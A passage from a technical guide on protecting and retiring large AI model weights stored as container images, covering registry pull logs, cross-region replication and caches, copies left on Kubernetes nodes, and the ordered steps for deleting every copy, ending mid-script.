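| Can strangers read the image? | Request part of a layer without a login from outside | The registry returns data |
| Would anyone notice an unusual pull? | Pull a harmless image from an account that normally never does so | No alert arrives |

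If a team can't fix everything at once, separate identities should come before separate repositories. Google had separate repositories when Unit 42 copied the images, but they gave no protection because the account was shared. Separate identities let an administrator restrict each one's access. The team still needs separate repositories to grant access to one model at a time if the registry sets permissions by repository.

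The deployment test is worth repeating after major changes to a cloud service, because the provider can alter its service agents' rights without any change to the customer's policies. On Vertex AI, the serving account could still read other models' files more than a year after the 2024 fixes.

### What pull logs show and what they miss

A registry's access log typically records which account requested an image, when, and from which network address. TrendAI lists missing audit logs among common registry mistakes, so the auditor should first confirm that logging is on.

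Alerts work best when they trigger on downloads of the weight layer, which the team can recognise by its digest. Manifest requests are a poor signal because the Always pull policy causes one at every container start. When nodes pull directly from the registry, each new node should normally download the weight layer once. Downloads beyond one per new node are worth investigating, as are any made by a person's account or from an address outside the serving network.

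Giving each model its own service account makes these alerts more precise. A request from one model's account for another model's image is then suspicious regardless of its time or origin, whereas it would look routine if the models shared an account.

When a service agent pulls an image, the registry log may name the agent and not the person whose request triggered the pull. If someone had copied a private image this way before Google's fix to Cloud Run, the log would probably have shown an ordinary pull by Google's agent. The team can check the cloud service's deployment log to find out who changed the service just before the pull.

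Some copies are outside the customer's registry. The images that Unit 42 downloaded were in Google's tenant project, so the customer's registry log probably wouldn't have shown those pulls. If the storage service keeps a log, reads of adapters and other model files in storage buckets appear there. A pull-through cache also hides activity, because the original registry receives requests only from the cache, not from the nodes that use the copy.

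Anonymous access is especially hard to reconstruct. On an affected Gitea server, the web server's log can show a request for a token without a login, followed by layer downloads. But ordinary pulls of public images look the same, and Gitea's default log doesn't record the identity in the token. NoScope therefore advises owners who kept sensitive images on an exposed server not to rule out a leak, and to replace any secrets in those images. Replacing a password makes the stolen copy useless, but owners have no similar remedy for stolen weights.

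The registry's log also misses pods that start from an image cached on the node. If the administrator has enabled Kubernetes' audit log, it can record who created a pod and which image the pod specified. The auditor can search this log for pods that used the model image but belonged to another team. Someone with root access to the node can copy the files without creating a pod, and only monitoring the node's files or outgoing traffic might detect this.

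## Replicating images to other regions and mirrors

A team that serves a model on several continents usually has more than one registry, and each registry's access log covers only that registry. Images reach the other registries through replication, which copies them by rule soon after someone pushes them, or through a pull-through cache, which copies an image only when a client requests it. Engineers use "mirror" for both, so a mirror on a network diagram may hold every model the company has pushed or only those recently requested.

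### What triggers a copy, and which account makes it

According to AWS's *Private image replication in Amazon ECR*, Amazon's Elastic Container Registry (ECR) replicates only images that someone pushes or restores from an archive after the replication rule exists. Most copies arrive within 30 minutes. Copies don't trigger further copies. If Oregon replicates to Virginia and Virginia replicates to Ohio, an image pushed in Oregon reaches Virginia but not Ohio.

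ECR replicates images using a service-linked role, an identity that AWS creates in the customer's account for this purpose. The destination account's registry policy must allow replication from another account, but the source repository needs no policy. Someone who can edit the source registry's replication settings can therefore send the weights to an outside account that allows it without changing the model's repository, and an auditor who reads only the repository's policy would miss this.

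Azure Container Registry treats all its regional copies, called geo-replicas, as one registry. Microsoft describes every replica as writable, and content pushed to any of them spreads to all the others. A new replica also receives the images already in the registry, so adding a region copies older models there.

In Google's Artifact Registry, the team chooses a location for each repository, either a single region or a multi-region such as "us", according to Google Cloud's *Repository overview*. To have the image elsewhere, the team can push it again to a second repository or set up a "remote repository", Google's name for a pull-through cache. The cache's upstream, the registry it fetches from, can be another Artifact Registry repository.

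Harbor, a registry that companies run themselves, gives the administrator the most choice over replication. Harbor's *Creating a Replication Rule* describes rules that push images to a remote registry or pull them from one. The administrator can run a rule by hand, schedule it, or set it to run whenever someone pushes an image. Harbor logs in to the remote registry with an account the administrator has saved.

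Pull-through caches also log in to the upstream registry with a saved account, and that account's rights matter more than those of the person requesting an image. Harbor's *Configure Proxy Cache* warns that anyone with access to the cache project can pull every image the saved account can read. Suppose a company sets up a cache for its web software and gives it an account that can read the whole upstream registry. A web developer who knows the name of the model image can then pull the weights through the cache, which keeps an unplanned copy of the 140 GB.

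An account with narrower rights prevents this. Microsoft's *Enable artifact cache to cache artifacts from another Azure Container Registry* describes a cache that uses a managed identity (an Azure account without a stored password) with a reader role limited to one upstream repository. The same approach works in Harbor if the upstream registry can restrict the saved account to one repository.

### Access rules and expiry dates stay behind

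ECR replication doesn't copy a repository's repository policy or its lifecycle policy, which deletes old images automatically. Suppose the model's repository in Frankfurt has a policy that denies pulls to everyone except the serving account. ECR creates the matching repository in Ohio without that policy. A data scientist whose role allows pulls from every repository in the company's account can then pull the model from Ohio, even though the Frankfurt policy blocks them.

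A repository creation template closes this gap by applying permissions, lifecycle rules and other settings to repositories that ECR creates for replication or caching. The administrator has to create the template before the first push, because otherwise the weights will already be in the unprotected repository by the time anyone notices it.

ACR avoids the problem because one set of credentials and role assignments governs all replicas, so adding a region adds no readers. However, an overly broad reader role gives access to the model in every region.

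How long a cache keeps a copy depends on its retention rule. Harbor creates a seven-day retention policy for each new cache project by default. Container Registry, a hosted service built on Harbor, creates none, so its caches keep all images until the customer adds a rule. In Quay, another registry program, an expired image disappears from view before garbage collection removes its data, with a default delay of 14 days according to Red Hat. Anyone relying on expiry should therefore check the rule on the actual server and add the collection delay.

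Google Cloud's *Artifact Registry release notes* announced connector repositories in July 2026. These forward every request to the upstream and keep no copy, so there are no cached images to expire. They are still in preview. A connector suits a region where a model server starts a few times a month, but it would be slow and expensive for 40 nodes that each need 140 GB.

### Deleting the original may leave the copies

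ECR replication never deletes or archives anything at the destination. If the team removes the model from Frankfurt, the copies in Ohio and every other destination remain. Moving a tag can also make a replicated copy harder to find. If the destination repository forbids changing tags and the team reuses the tag "v1" for a new model, the new image arrives without that tag, and a search for "v1" there finds only the old image.

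ACR replicates deletions to other regions, but not immediately. According to the registry team's 2026 operating guide, on Microsoft's *azure red hat openshift* blog page, a region can still serve a deleted image until the deletion arrives there. Geo-replicas are a poor backup because accidental deletions spread too.

Harbor doesn't replicate deletions under manual or scheduled replication rules. Under an event-based rule, it replicates them only if the administrator ticks "Delete remote resources when locally deleted". Container Registry also lists replicating deletions as optional.

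VMware says Harbor stops serving a cached image once the upstream has deleted it, but NumSpot, a cloud provider that offers Harbor, says it keeps serving the cached version. The two may be describing different versions or settings. A team can check whether its own server still serves deleted images by caching a small harmless image, deleting it upstream and requesting it again. Even if the request fails, the layer may still be on the cache's disk.

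The table compares the four services. "Assume not" means a team should treat the cached copy as independent unless a test shows otherwise.

| Service | Deletion reaches replicas | Deletion reaches caches | Access rules on the copy | Limits by repository or tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ECR | No | Assume not | Not copied; a template can set them on new repositories | By repository prefix, not by tag |
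| Azure Container Registry | Yes, after a delay | Assume not | Shared by all replicas; a cache follows the rules of its own registry | None for geo-replication; a cache rule names the repositories it covers |
| Google Artifact Registry | No replication rules; delete from each repository | Assume not | Project-wide grants cover every repository in the project; repository grants aren't copied | The team chooses a location for each repository |
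| Harbor | Only under an event-based rule with the deletion option | Disputed; test it | Not copied; the destination's own rules apply | By name and tag |

### Six copies before the first server starts

Suppose the company with the 140 GB model pushes it to Frankfurt and replicates it to Ohio and Tokyo. Each of the three regions also has a pull-through cache close to its GPU nodes. The deployment pipeline requests the image through each cache in advance to avoid a long delay on the first server.

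| Step | Stores that hold the layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Push to Frankfurt | 1 | 140 GB |
| Replication to Ohio and Tokyo | 3 | 420 GB |
| One request through each of the three caches | 6 | 840 GB |

The company now has 840 GB of weights in six places, and none of its 120 serving nodes has pulled the image yet. If the team uses Dragonfly, there may be more copies, because Qi and colleagues describe how Harbor can use Dragonfly to place a model on chosen nodes before a service scales up.

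Half of these copies are probably unnecessary. A cache adds little in a region that already has a replica, unless the nodes are in a separate data centre with a slow link to the cloud. Dropping the caches would leave three copies. Dropping the replicas and caching only in Ohio and Tokyo would also leave three, but those two caches would stay empty until someone needed the model, and their copies could expire afterwards.

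A broad replication rule can copy the model to regions that don't serve it. Suppose the company's website runs in eight regions, including the three that serve the model, and years ago an engineer set up a replication rule with no filter to make the website's images available in all eight. AWS's *Configuring private image replication in Amazon ECR* explains that a rule without a filter copies every repository. AWS's *Private image replication examples for Amazon ECR* includes a rule of this kind, with two destination regions and no filter.

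When the AI team pushes its first model, the weights go to all eight regions, including five that have no GPU nodes and will never serve it. The copies in those five regions add 700 GB, bringing the total to 1,540 GB with the caches. Every later model of the same size adds another 700 GB of unused copies. The AI team did not choose this, and the engineer who wrote the replication rule had no models to consider. ECR allows up to 25 destinations, so one push could leave as many as 26 registry copies.

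An administrator who checks only a registry's storage quota can miss the extra copies. Azure counts an image once towards the quota but bills for each replica, so the 140 GB layer in eight regions uses 140 GB of quota and is billed as 1,120 GB.

Security tools can also encourage broad rules. Spectral documents an automated check that flags an ECR registry with no replication rules, on the ground that replication helps with disaster recovery. The check only tests whether the list of rules is empty, so a rule that copies a single software repository to one other region would satisfy it.

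### When a replica is worth having

Replication saves the most money where many nodes pull the same image. If 40 nodes in Ohio pull the model from Frankfurt, 5.6 TB crosses between regions. With a replica in Ohio, only 140 GB does, because the nodes pull from the local copy. Microsoft confirms that in-region pulls avoid the cross-region charge, although the customer still pays for the initial transfer and for storage at each replica. Replicating to a region with no nodes adds both of those costs without any savings.

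The gain in speed is less certain. AWS (2025) attributes faster start-up to the lower latency of pulls within a region. Latency matters a lot for an image made of many small layers, but the time to move and unpack 140 GB depends mostly on bandwidth and the node's processor. A replica helps if the link between regions is the bottleneck, which a team can check by timing one pull from each region.

The best reason to replicate to a second region is to keep images available during an outage. On Azure, the registry's shared address switches automatically to a healthy replica within minutes. Downloads already in progress don't switch, so a node halfway through a 140 GB layer may have to start again. ECR addresses include the region, so teams using ECR have to redirect their deployments to the surviving copy themselves.

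None of this justifies copying the image to eight regions. In the example, Frankfurt, Ohio and Tokyo back each other up. A fourth copy would matter only if all three failed together, and even then a region without GPUs couldn't run the model. If a company serves a model in only one region, a single replica elsewhere is a reasonable precaution, particularly when the original weights are also kept in protected storage.

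But each destination adds people who can reach the weights. When a registry replicates an image to another AWS account, that account's administrators control the copy and can grant access to it. A self-run Harbor server in another office has its own administrators, as does the machine it runs on.

Replicating to a new region may also put the data in another country, where local courts could have authority over it and where a customer's contract may forbid storing it. ECR can't replicate from its ordinary regions to those in China, but the company has to know which of the ordinary regions are allowed. Google Cloud lets an organisation restrict where anyone can create a repository. The restriction doesn't move existing repositories, so the team has to relocate those and delete the originals.

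When a model is retired, someone has to delete every copy. An outage can delay this on Azure, because customers can't remove a replica while the registry's home region, where they created the registry, is down.

### Limiting replication to the regions that serve the model

The easiest time to restrict replication is before the first push, because ECR leaves existing copies in place when the rule changes. A team can work through these steps:

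1. List the regions where the model actually runs, using the deployments and not the existing replication settings. Add at most one region for recovery if the model runs in only one.
2. Keep the weights in a separate model image with its own repository. If they are baked into the server image, any rule that copies the server copies them too.
3. Replace any rule that has no filter. ECR's filters only include repositories, so the website's rule has to name the software prefixes it needs, and the models need a rule of their own.
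4. Set the permissions and expiry rules for each destination, with a template on ECR or by hand elsewhere.
5. Push a small test image under the models' prefix and look for it in every region the company uses, including those where it shouldn't appear.
6. Delete the copies that the old rule left behind, and enter the remaining ones in the register.

For the example, the models' rule on ECR would look like this:

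```
{
  "rules": [{
    "destinations": [
      { "region": "us-east-2", "registryId": "111122223333" },
      { "region": "ap-northeast-1", "registryId": "111122223333" }
    ],
    "repositoryFilters": [
      { "filter": "models/", "filterType": "PREFIX_MATCH" }
    ]
  }]
}
```

Without the slash at the end of `models/`, the filter would also match a repository called `models-experimental`. ECR can't filter by tag, so a team that wants to replicate only finished models should keep its experiments under a different prefix. In Harbor, one rule can filter by both name and tag, and an image must match every condition to be replicated.

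ACR geo-replication has no such filter, so the practical solution is to keep models in a separate registry and replicate it only to the regions where they run. Microsoft also offers connected registries, which synchronise chosen repositories to a company's own site. Here too, reducing the permissions doesn't remove images that have already arrived, according to Microsoft's *azure container registry* blog page.

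To withdraw a model from a region, the team should first change the replication rule, then wait for any copying in progress to finish, and then delete the replica. If the team deletes the replica before changing the rule, the next push could bring the weights back. On Azure, taking a replica out of routing isn't enough, because the replica stops serving requests to the shared address but still receives every new image.

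### A register of destinations

The register records each place that can receive the weights, including caches that are still empty. Rules and addresses go stale quickly, so each entry needs an owner who confirms it. In the example, after the company has dropped the caches in Frankfurt and Ohio but kept the one in its Tokyo data centre, the register could look like this:

| Location | How the weights arrive | Who controls access | Expiry | Reason for the copy |
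|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, ECR | Push from the build pipeline | AI platform team | None; deleted at retirement | Primary copy; serves Europe |
| Ohio, ECR | Replication rule for `models/` | AI platform team, through a template | None; needs its own deletion | Serves North America |
| Tokyo, ECR | Replication rule for `models/` | AI platform team, through a template | None; needs its own deletion | Source for the Tokyo cache; recovery |
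| Tokyo data centre, Harbor | Pull-through cache | Tokyo operations team | 7 days, plus time for garbage collection | Serves Japan over a slow link |

The model's digest belongs at the top of the register.

The team should compare the register with the live settings every few months and whenever it opens or closes a region. AWS's *Private registry settings in Amazon ECR* notes that each region has its own replication and cache settings, so checking Frankfurt alone would miss a rule added in Ohio. The command `aws ecr describe-registry` shows the replication settings for one region, so the auditor has to run it for every region in every account. On Azure, `az acr replication list` shows all of a registry's replicas.

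Harbor's web interface may not list every cached image. In a GitHub issue, users reported that some cached images didn't appear there but still counted towards the storage quota. If quota usage is 140 GB higher than the total size of the listed images, the difference may well be an unlisted model.

Traffic figures can show which replicas are no longer needed. Azure reports outgoing data by region and separates client downloads from replication. A region with no layer downloads for several months is a candidate for removal, unless the team keeps it for recovery. The figures aren't broken down by repository, so they can't show whether a particular model is still downloaded in a region unless the registry holds only that model.

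## Finding and removing images that stay on serving nodes

A register that lists only registries and caches omits the largest group of copies, which are on the serving nodes. In the three-region example, 120 nodes serve the model, and each keeps the image on disk after the last pod has ended. Kubernetes has no command for deleting an image from all of them. To remove the weights, the team has to know where the runtime stores them, when the kubelet would delete them on its own, and which tools might put them back.

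### What a pull leaves on disk

containerd normally stores each image twice. It downloads the layers into its content store, where, according to containerd's *Content Flow*, they have the same format as in the registry. A container can't run from these archives, so containerd also unpacks every layer into a snapshot, a directory of ordinary files. On a standard Linux installation, both are under `/var/lib/containerd`.

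| Form | Folder | File or folder name |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded layer | `io.containerd.content.v1.content/blobs/sha256` | The layer's digest |
| Unpacked files | `io.containerd.snapshotter.v1.overlayfs/snapshots` | A plain number, such as 1 or 2 |

Searching the disk for a file named after the digest therefore finds only the download.

Each node stores the 140 GB model twice, as a compressed layer and as unpacked files. Together they take up about 280 GB, because weights barely compress. Across 120 nodes, that is 240 copies and about 33.6 TB. The security team has to guard all 120 machines, since a thief with root access to a node needs only one of its two copies. The clean-up, however, isn't finished until all 240 copies are gone.

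Turning on containerd's `discard_unpacked_layers` setting halves the number of copies to 120 by letting containerd delete the download after unpacking it. The setting is off by default, according to containerd's *CRI Plugin Config Guide*. Version 2.1 pulls images through a new component, the transfer service, which doesn't support discarding, so with the setting on, containerd goes back to the older way of pulling and logs a warning. Karp (2025), in *hello containerd 2.1*, describes the transfer service as groundwork for features such as plugins that verify images, so a team that discards downloads may have to do without some of those features.

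Managed services can change the default. GitLab's *Find solution for "failed to get reader from content store" error* suggests that Google's Kubernetes service turned discarding on, because GitLab's engineers listed turning it off as a possible fix for failed pulls. Google may have changed this since, and checking the content store of one node is a faster way to find out than reading about defaults.

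CRI-O keeps its data in `/var/lib/containers/storage`. Red Hat's *image garbage collection in openshift* describes each image there as a collection of regular files, and CRI-O normally keeps only this unpacked form. 120 CRI-O nodes that had each pulled the same image would therefore hold 120 copies of it.

CRI-O can also read images from additional locations, including a network share that all nodes mount. The documentation of OKD, the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift platform, suggests this for large AI models. One copy on a share could replace 120 copies on the nodes. But the nodes can only read the share, so a removal command on a node leaves the weights on the share, and somebody has to delete them there. The feature is still a preview that Red Hat doesn't recommend for production.

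According to Arch Linux's *crio.conf(5)*, CRI-O can wipe its images after an upgrade and clear its storage after an improper shutdown. A power failure might delete a retired model from some nodes and leave it on others, so these automatic wipes don't replace a deliberate clean-up.

Lazy loading can leave a full set of weights in the loader's cache, because a language-model server reads them all. Karp says lazy loading also works for image volumes in containerd 2.1. The cache's location depends on the loader. OKD's example for the stargz loader uses `/var/lib/stargz-store`, outside the runtime's usual folder. Amazon's SOCI loader can also download and unpack layers in parallel. The *container runtime plugins* documentation for Bottlerocket, Amazon's operating system for container hosts, lists a separate discard setting for that mode, so changing only containerd's own setting may not affect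 SOCI.

### Why the image outlives the pod

The kubelet keeps an image after the last pod using it ends, so that the next pod can start without a download. The image then counts as unused, and the kubelet's garbage collection determines how long it stays.

The kubelet runs this collection for images every five minutes, according to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*. The defaults below come from Kubernetes' *Kubelet Configuration (v1beta1)*.

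| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `imageGCHighThresholdPercent` | 85 | Above this share of disk use, the kubelet starts deleting unused images |
| `imageGCLowThresholdPercent` | 80 | The kubelet stops deleting at this share |
| `imageMinimumGCAge` | 2 minutes | The kubelet spares an unused image younger than this |
| `imageMaximumGCAge` | 0 (off) | The kubelet deletes an image unused for longer than this, however empty the disk is |

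When disk usage exceeds the upper threshold, the kubelet deletes unused images, starting with the one unused the longest, until usage falls to the lower threshold. An image's contents don't affect this order, so one containing a secret model gets no priority for deletion over one containing a small public library.

The kubelet's garbage collection skips images that a container still uses. Even a stopped container can protect its image, because the kubelet has to remove the container before it can remove the image. The kubelet also skips pinned images, which are marked in the container runtime as protected from collection. Tencent Cloud reproduces the kubelet code that makes both exceptions. By default, containerd pins only the "pause" image, a tiny helper that every pod needs, but an administrator can add others under `pinned_images`.

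Loading an image by hand doesn't pin it, so the kubelet can still delete it. Red Hat's *How to prevent Kubelet's garbage collection from removing pinned images?* describes a customer who loaded a troubleshooting image onto a device whose disk was more than 85% full, only for the kubelet to delete it each time. A team whose preloaded model keeps disappearing this way might well pin the image, but the weights then stay on the disk until someone remembers to unpin it.

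### How long a retired model can stay

Suppose each serving node has a 3.84 TB disk. The kubelet starts collection when the disk is more than 85% full, or at about 3.26 TB. The operating system, software and logs take up 300 GB, the current model 280 GB in its two forms, and a retired model another 280 GB. The total is 860 GB, or 22% of the disk, so the kubelet does not delete anything.

If the team never deploys another model, the retired weights can stay for as long as the disk lasts. If it deploys a new 140 GB model every three months, eight more fit below the threshold. The kubelet wouldn't delete the oldest model until the ninth new one pushed the disk over the threshold, after 27 months. Just before that, every node would hold ten models, nine of them retired.

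On a 1 TB disk, the same 860 GB would exceed the 850 GB threshold, and the kubelet would probably delete the retired model within minutes. So a company that buys larger disks for its GPU nodes also keeps leftover weights on them longer, most likely without noticing.

Lowering the thresholds would start image collection earlier, but the right percentage depends on the disk and everything else stored there, and changes with each new model. Letting the disks fill up also risks pod evictions. By default, the kubelet can start evicting pods when less than 15% of the image disk is free, the same point at which it starts collecting images.

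### Setting a maximum age

The age limit suits leftover weights better than a disk threshold. Kubernetes' *KEP-4210* (2023), the proposal behind it, gives old images from cluster upgrades as the reason for adding it, and the feature became stable in v1.35. An administrator who wants unused images gone after a week adds one line to the kubelet's configuration:

```
imageMaximumGCAge: 168h
```

The proposal describes this clean-up as "best effort". The kubelet can only request that the runtime remove an image. It checks every five minutes, so removal can come up to five minutes late, which hardly matters for a limit of a week.

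The kubelet loses its record of when each image was last used whenever it restarts, so the count of unused days starts again. If a configuration tool restarts the kubelet every Sunday, a ten-day limit on unused images never takes effect. The team can compare the limit with the usual time between restarts, then either shorten the limit or stop the unnecessary restarts.

The limit applies to every image on the node, not just to models. KEP-4210 warns that with a limit shorter than a week, a weekly job would have to pull its image again for every run. For a 140 GB model, each pull adds a wait of six to nine minutes, going by Kliukovkin's measurements. The limit should therefore exceed the longest normal gap between uses. Four days is enough for a model that the team switches off at weekends, but a model that runs for a monthly report needs a limit of more than a month, or the node will have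 to download it again for each report.

The kubelet counts the images it has collected in the metric `kubelet_image_garbage_collected_total`, with a separate reason for those that reached the age limit. If the count for that reason stays at zero for months on nodes that have served several models, the limit probably isn't working. A steep rise suggests that the limit is too short and that nodes are repeatedly deleting and pulling the same images.

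### Copies made to speed up start-up

A team can pre-pull a model image before any model server needs it by using a DaemonSet, a Kubernetes object that runs one pod on every node. The kubelet pulls the image named in the pod, so the weights are already on disk when a model server starts. If the DaemonSet keeps its pods running, the image stays in use even after the last model server has gone, and the kubelet doesn't remove it under either the disk threshold or the age limit. Deleting the image by hand is only a temporary fix, because the kubelet pulls it again when the pod restarts.

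A machine image, the disk template from which a cloud provider creates new virtual machines, can also include the model. To make one, an engineer typically pulls the model on a machine and takes a disk snapshot, which is a copy of the whole disk and is unrelated to containerd's snapshots of layers. A disk snapshot that covers `/var/lib/containerd` contains both forms of the weights. So do ordinary backups of a node's disk, even if the person who scheduled them didn't know about the model.

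The cloud account's storage permissions control access to a disk snapshot. Someone who can create a disk from the snapshot can attach it to their own machine and copy the files without contacting the registry or the cluster. A machine image in each of the three regions therefore adds three copies to protect, and every older version the team keeps adds three more.

Replacing a node normally removes its data, but a replacement made from such a snapshot brings the weights back. Suppose the team deletes a retired model from all 120 nodes on a Friday. When traffic rises on Saturday, the cluster automatically adds ten nodes from the old machine image, which brings back twenty copies. The registry's log has no record of a pull because the new nodes didn't pull the model. The new kubelets also start counting towards the age limit from zero. Under the default rules for cached images, any pod on these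 nodes can use the preloaded weights.

When a cloud provider replaces a node using its own standard machine image, the new node doesn't have the images that were pre-pulled onto the old one. The Kubernetes documentation warns that pre-pulled images are unreliable on such clusters for this reason. This is an advantage when a model has been retired, because its image isn't carried over to the new node.

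Managed caching can store model weights outside the container runtime, so a list of container images doesn't show them. AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching* describes two kinds of cache in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, a service for running clusters of AI machines. The image cache pulls the server's container image onto chosen nodes in advance. The weights cache downloads model files from Amazon's storage services to the node's fast local disk, by default under `/opt/dlami/nvme`, and pods mount them read-only.

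Every HyperPod deployment has its own cache folder, so two deployments that serve the same model on one node store the weights twice. When the team deletes a deployment, HyperPod removes that deployment's weight files from the nodes. AWS doesn't promise to remove the pre-pulled image, so an image with baked-in weights will probably stay until the kubelet or an administrator deletes it. If a node fails while the deployment still exists, HyperPod fills the cache again on the replacement node.

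HyperPod labels each node whose cache is ready, which gives the team a quick list of places to check:

```
kubectl get nodes --show-labels | grep "cache-ready"
```

The team should save this list before deleting the deployment, because the deletion may also remove the labels. If a node was offline during the deletion, the team should check its cache folder separately.

### Removing a model from every node

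Clean-up works best when the team has the weight layer's digest as well as the image's name, because several images can share that layer. If different builds packed the weights into different archives, the team needs each archive's digest.

To keep the weights from coming back, the team should stop the pre-pulling jobs, the managed caches and any automatic scaling that uses a machine image containing the model. The team can build a clean machine image, switch the cluster to it, and then delete the old image and its disk snapshots, which some clouds treat as separate objects.

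**Find the nodes that hold the image.** Kubernetes publishes a list of images for each node, and an administrator can search it without logging in to the machines. By default the list has at most 50 entries, so an image can be on the disk and missing from the list. Setting `nodeStatusMaxImages` to -1 removes the cap. The list is still only a first look, because it says nothing about other caches. A search on the node itself is more reliable. With containerd, the administrator can run:

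```
WEIGHTS=sha256:3f9c…
ctr -n k8s.io content ls | grep "$WEIGHTS"
ctr -n k8s.io images list
```

Searching for the digest prints the layer and the manifests that refer to it, since containerd stores those references as labels. If two server images share the weights, both manifests appear. The labels also record the repository a layer came from, which helps identify an unfamiliar large file. On nodes that discard downloads, the search may find nothing even though the unpacked weights are there, so the administrator should also look for the manifests' digests in the image list.

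The option `-n k8s.io`, which is easy to forget, selects the section of containerd's records that Kubernetes uses. Without it, `ctr` looks in a different section and can show an empty list even when the node holds model weights. The image list also shows labels, and Broadcom's *Pause image not pinned in TKGi* uses the list to confirm whether an image is pinned. According to containerd's *package labels* (2025), the label that marks an image as pinned ends in `.pinned`.

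Before removing an image, the administrator deletes the deployments that use it and then runs `crictl ps -a` to check for remaining containers, including stopped ones. If a pod mounts the weights as an image volume, this list doesn't show it under the model's image, because its container runs the server's image. The administrator finds these pods by searching the pod specifications.

If an administrator deletes an image while a container still uses it, the image's name can disappear from the list while the unpacked weights stay on disk, so it is important to check for such containers first. containerd's *Garbage Collection* explains that containerd keeps any data that something else refers to, and a container refers to the snapshots beneath it.

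**Remove the image.** `crictl rmi` asks the runtime to delete it:

```
crictl rmi registry.example/models/m1@sha256:77ab…
```

The administrator has to do this for every image on the node that shares the weight layer.

Removing one named image after the containers using it have stopped is much less risky than running an external clean-up tool that deletes things by its own rules. Kubernetes advises against such tools because they can interfere with the kubelet and remove containers that should exist. With 120 nodes, the team will want to automate the removal command, for example with a DaemonSet that can reach the runtime's socket. Access to that socket effectively gives control of the node, so the DaemonSet should run only a reviewed script and be deleted once the work is finished.

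**Check the disk.** A successful reply isn't enough. In a bug report on GitHub, a user deleted an image from inside a pod, received no error, and then found the image's files still on the node. The maintainers asked for logs, and the cause remained unclear. The report concerns containerd 1.6.6, an old version, but checking takes less than a minute:

```
ctr -n k8s.io content ls | grep "$WEIGHTS"
ctr -n k8s.io snapshot ls
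find /var/lib/containerd -type f -size +1G
```

The first command should print nothing. The snapshot list is harder to read because its keys generally aren't the layers' digests. `ctr content ls` prints the label of the image's configuration, which contains the snapshot key. The administrator can note this key before the removal and check afterwards that it is gone. The search for large files needs no preparation and finds both forms if the weight files are over a gigabyte. It should also cover `/var/lib/containers/storage` on CRI-O nodes and the folders of any lazy loader or weights cache.

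Files can remain for a short time after a correct removal. containerd deletes data in the background unless a program asks it to wait, and deleting 140 GB of unpacked files takes a while. A program can also hold data with a lease, a temporary claim on layers or snapshots. Leases created in containerd's usual way expire after 24 hours if the program crashes, but others have no expiry. If the weights are still there the next day, the administrator can list leases with `ctr -n k8s.io leases ls` and check for a `containerd.io/gc.root` label, which tells containerd to keep data even if nothing refers to it.

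Deleting the files also doesn't necessarily erase the data from the drive, where specialists may be able to recover it.

Some nodes won't confirm the removal because they are switched off, under repair or cut off from the network. Others may have left the cluster with their disks intact and no longer appear in any Kubernetes list. To find these nodes, the team should compare the nodes that confirmed with a longer record, such as the cloud provider's list of machines and disks or the registry's log of who downloaded the weight layer. If 116 of the 120 nodes confirm, eight copies may be left.

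If nobody needs a virtual machine, the simplest option is to delete it and its disk. A physical server that will return can be cleaned when it starts. A clean-up DaemonSet does this automatically if the team leaves it in place for a few weeks, because Kubernetes runs the DaemonSet's pod on each node that rejoins. A server that goes back to a leasing company or to the manufacturer for repair won't rejoin, so its disk needs cleaning before it leaves the building.

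### Deletion on demand, an age limit or new nodes

| Method | When the weights go | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on demand | Within minutes on nodes that respond | Offline nodes and copies outside the runtime's store | Root access to every node and a check of each disk |
| Maximum image age | After the limit, counted from the last use or the last kubelet restart | Images still in use, pinned images and other caches | New downloads of rarely used images |
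| Node replacement | As each old disk is destroyed | Disk snapshots, and old disks that someone keeps | Spare GPU machines and a new download of the current model on each |

Replacing the machine is the most thorough method for rented nodes. It removes the runtime's two copies, the lazy loader's cache and any download folder the team has forgotten, provided the provider destroys the old disk and the new machine starts from a clean image. Replacement is slow, however. If the team replaces ten of the 120 nodes at a time and each new node takes up to ten minutes to pull the current 140 GB model, the downloads alone can take up to two hours. GPU machines can also be scarce, so a team that gives one back may not get another when it wants it. On the company's own hardware, wiping the disk and reinstalling the system has the same effect.

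An age limit needs the least work and removes forgotten models, including some on nodes that were offline during a clean-up. It can't guarantee removal by a firm deadline, because one restart or stray pod extends the wait. A model shouldn't be reported as deleted merely because its limit has passed.

These methods work well together for private weights. An age limit of a week or two on all model-serving nodes keeps leftover images from piling up between retirements. When a model's owner or a contract requires deletion by a set date, the team removes the image on demand and checks every disk. It can then replace the nodes at the next routine upgrade, which costs little extra because the upgrade needs new machines anyway. For a public model, the team can leave the kubelet to remove old copies unless it wants the disk space back.

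## Retiring a model and checking that its copies are gone

To retire a private model, the team has to stop the systems that make new copies, delete the existing copies in every store, and then look for any it missed. Clearing every node does little good if the nodes can pull the same image from a registry again.

The team also has to decide which files count as the model. It needs every digest under which the weights have been stored, including that of the 35 GB version. There may be more digests in Amazon's registry, ECR, if the model was split across layers. According to AWS's *Amazon ECR now supports image layers up to 200 GB* (2026), ECR has accepted layers of that size only since August 2026, and only in images pushed with Docker. Before then, customers had to split a very large model across several layers or keep it elsewhere. The earlier limit of 50 GB per layer still applies to uploads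 through AWS's own tools. Under that limit, a 140 GB model needs at least three layers, each with its own digest.

### The steps and the reasons for their order

1. List every manifest that contains one of the digests, in every repository and region. After the deletion, the team could no longer tell which images used the layer. The team should save the pull logs and the lists of nodes at the same time.
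2. Stop the deployments, builds, pre-pulling jobs and replication rules that handle the model. Any of them could put back a copy that the team has just deleted.
3. Withdraw the right to pull the image, including the rights of the accounts saved in pull-through caches. If the team did this before stopping the deployments, running services could fail at their next restart. If it waited until after the deletion, people could keep downloading the weights in the meantime. One account should keep read access for the checks.
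4. Delete the manifests by digest.
5. Run garbage collection in the registries that the company operates itself. It frees only layers that no manifest refers to, so running it earlier would leave the weights in place.
6. Clear the replicas, caches, nodes and build stores. The caches come after the main registry because they could otherwise fetch the image again.
7. Check every store on the list and in the register of destinations.
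8. Write down what nobody could check, why, and who will follow it up.

A suspected theft changes the order. The team should then withdraw pull rights at once and accept that some servers may not restart.

### Listing the manifests

A search by tag would miss any image whose tag has moved, so the team has to read the manifests themselves. On ECR, the following script prints the repository and digest of every manifest that contains the weight layer, whose digest is in `WEIGHTS`:

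```
for repo in $(aws ecr describe-repositories \
    --query 'repositories[].repositoryName' --output text); do
  for image in $(aws ecr list-images --repository-name "$repo" \
      --query 'imageIds[].imageDigest' --output text); do
    aws ecr batch-get-image --repository-name "$repo" \
      --image-ids imageDigest="$image" \
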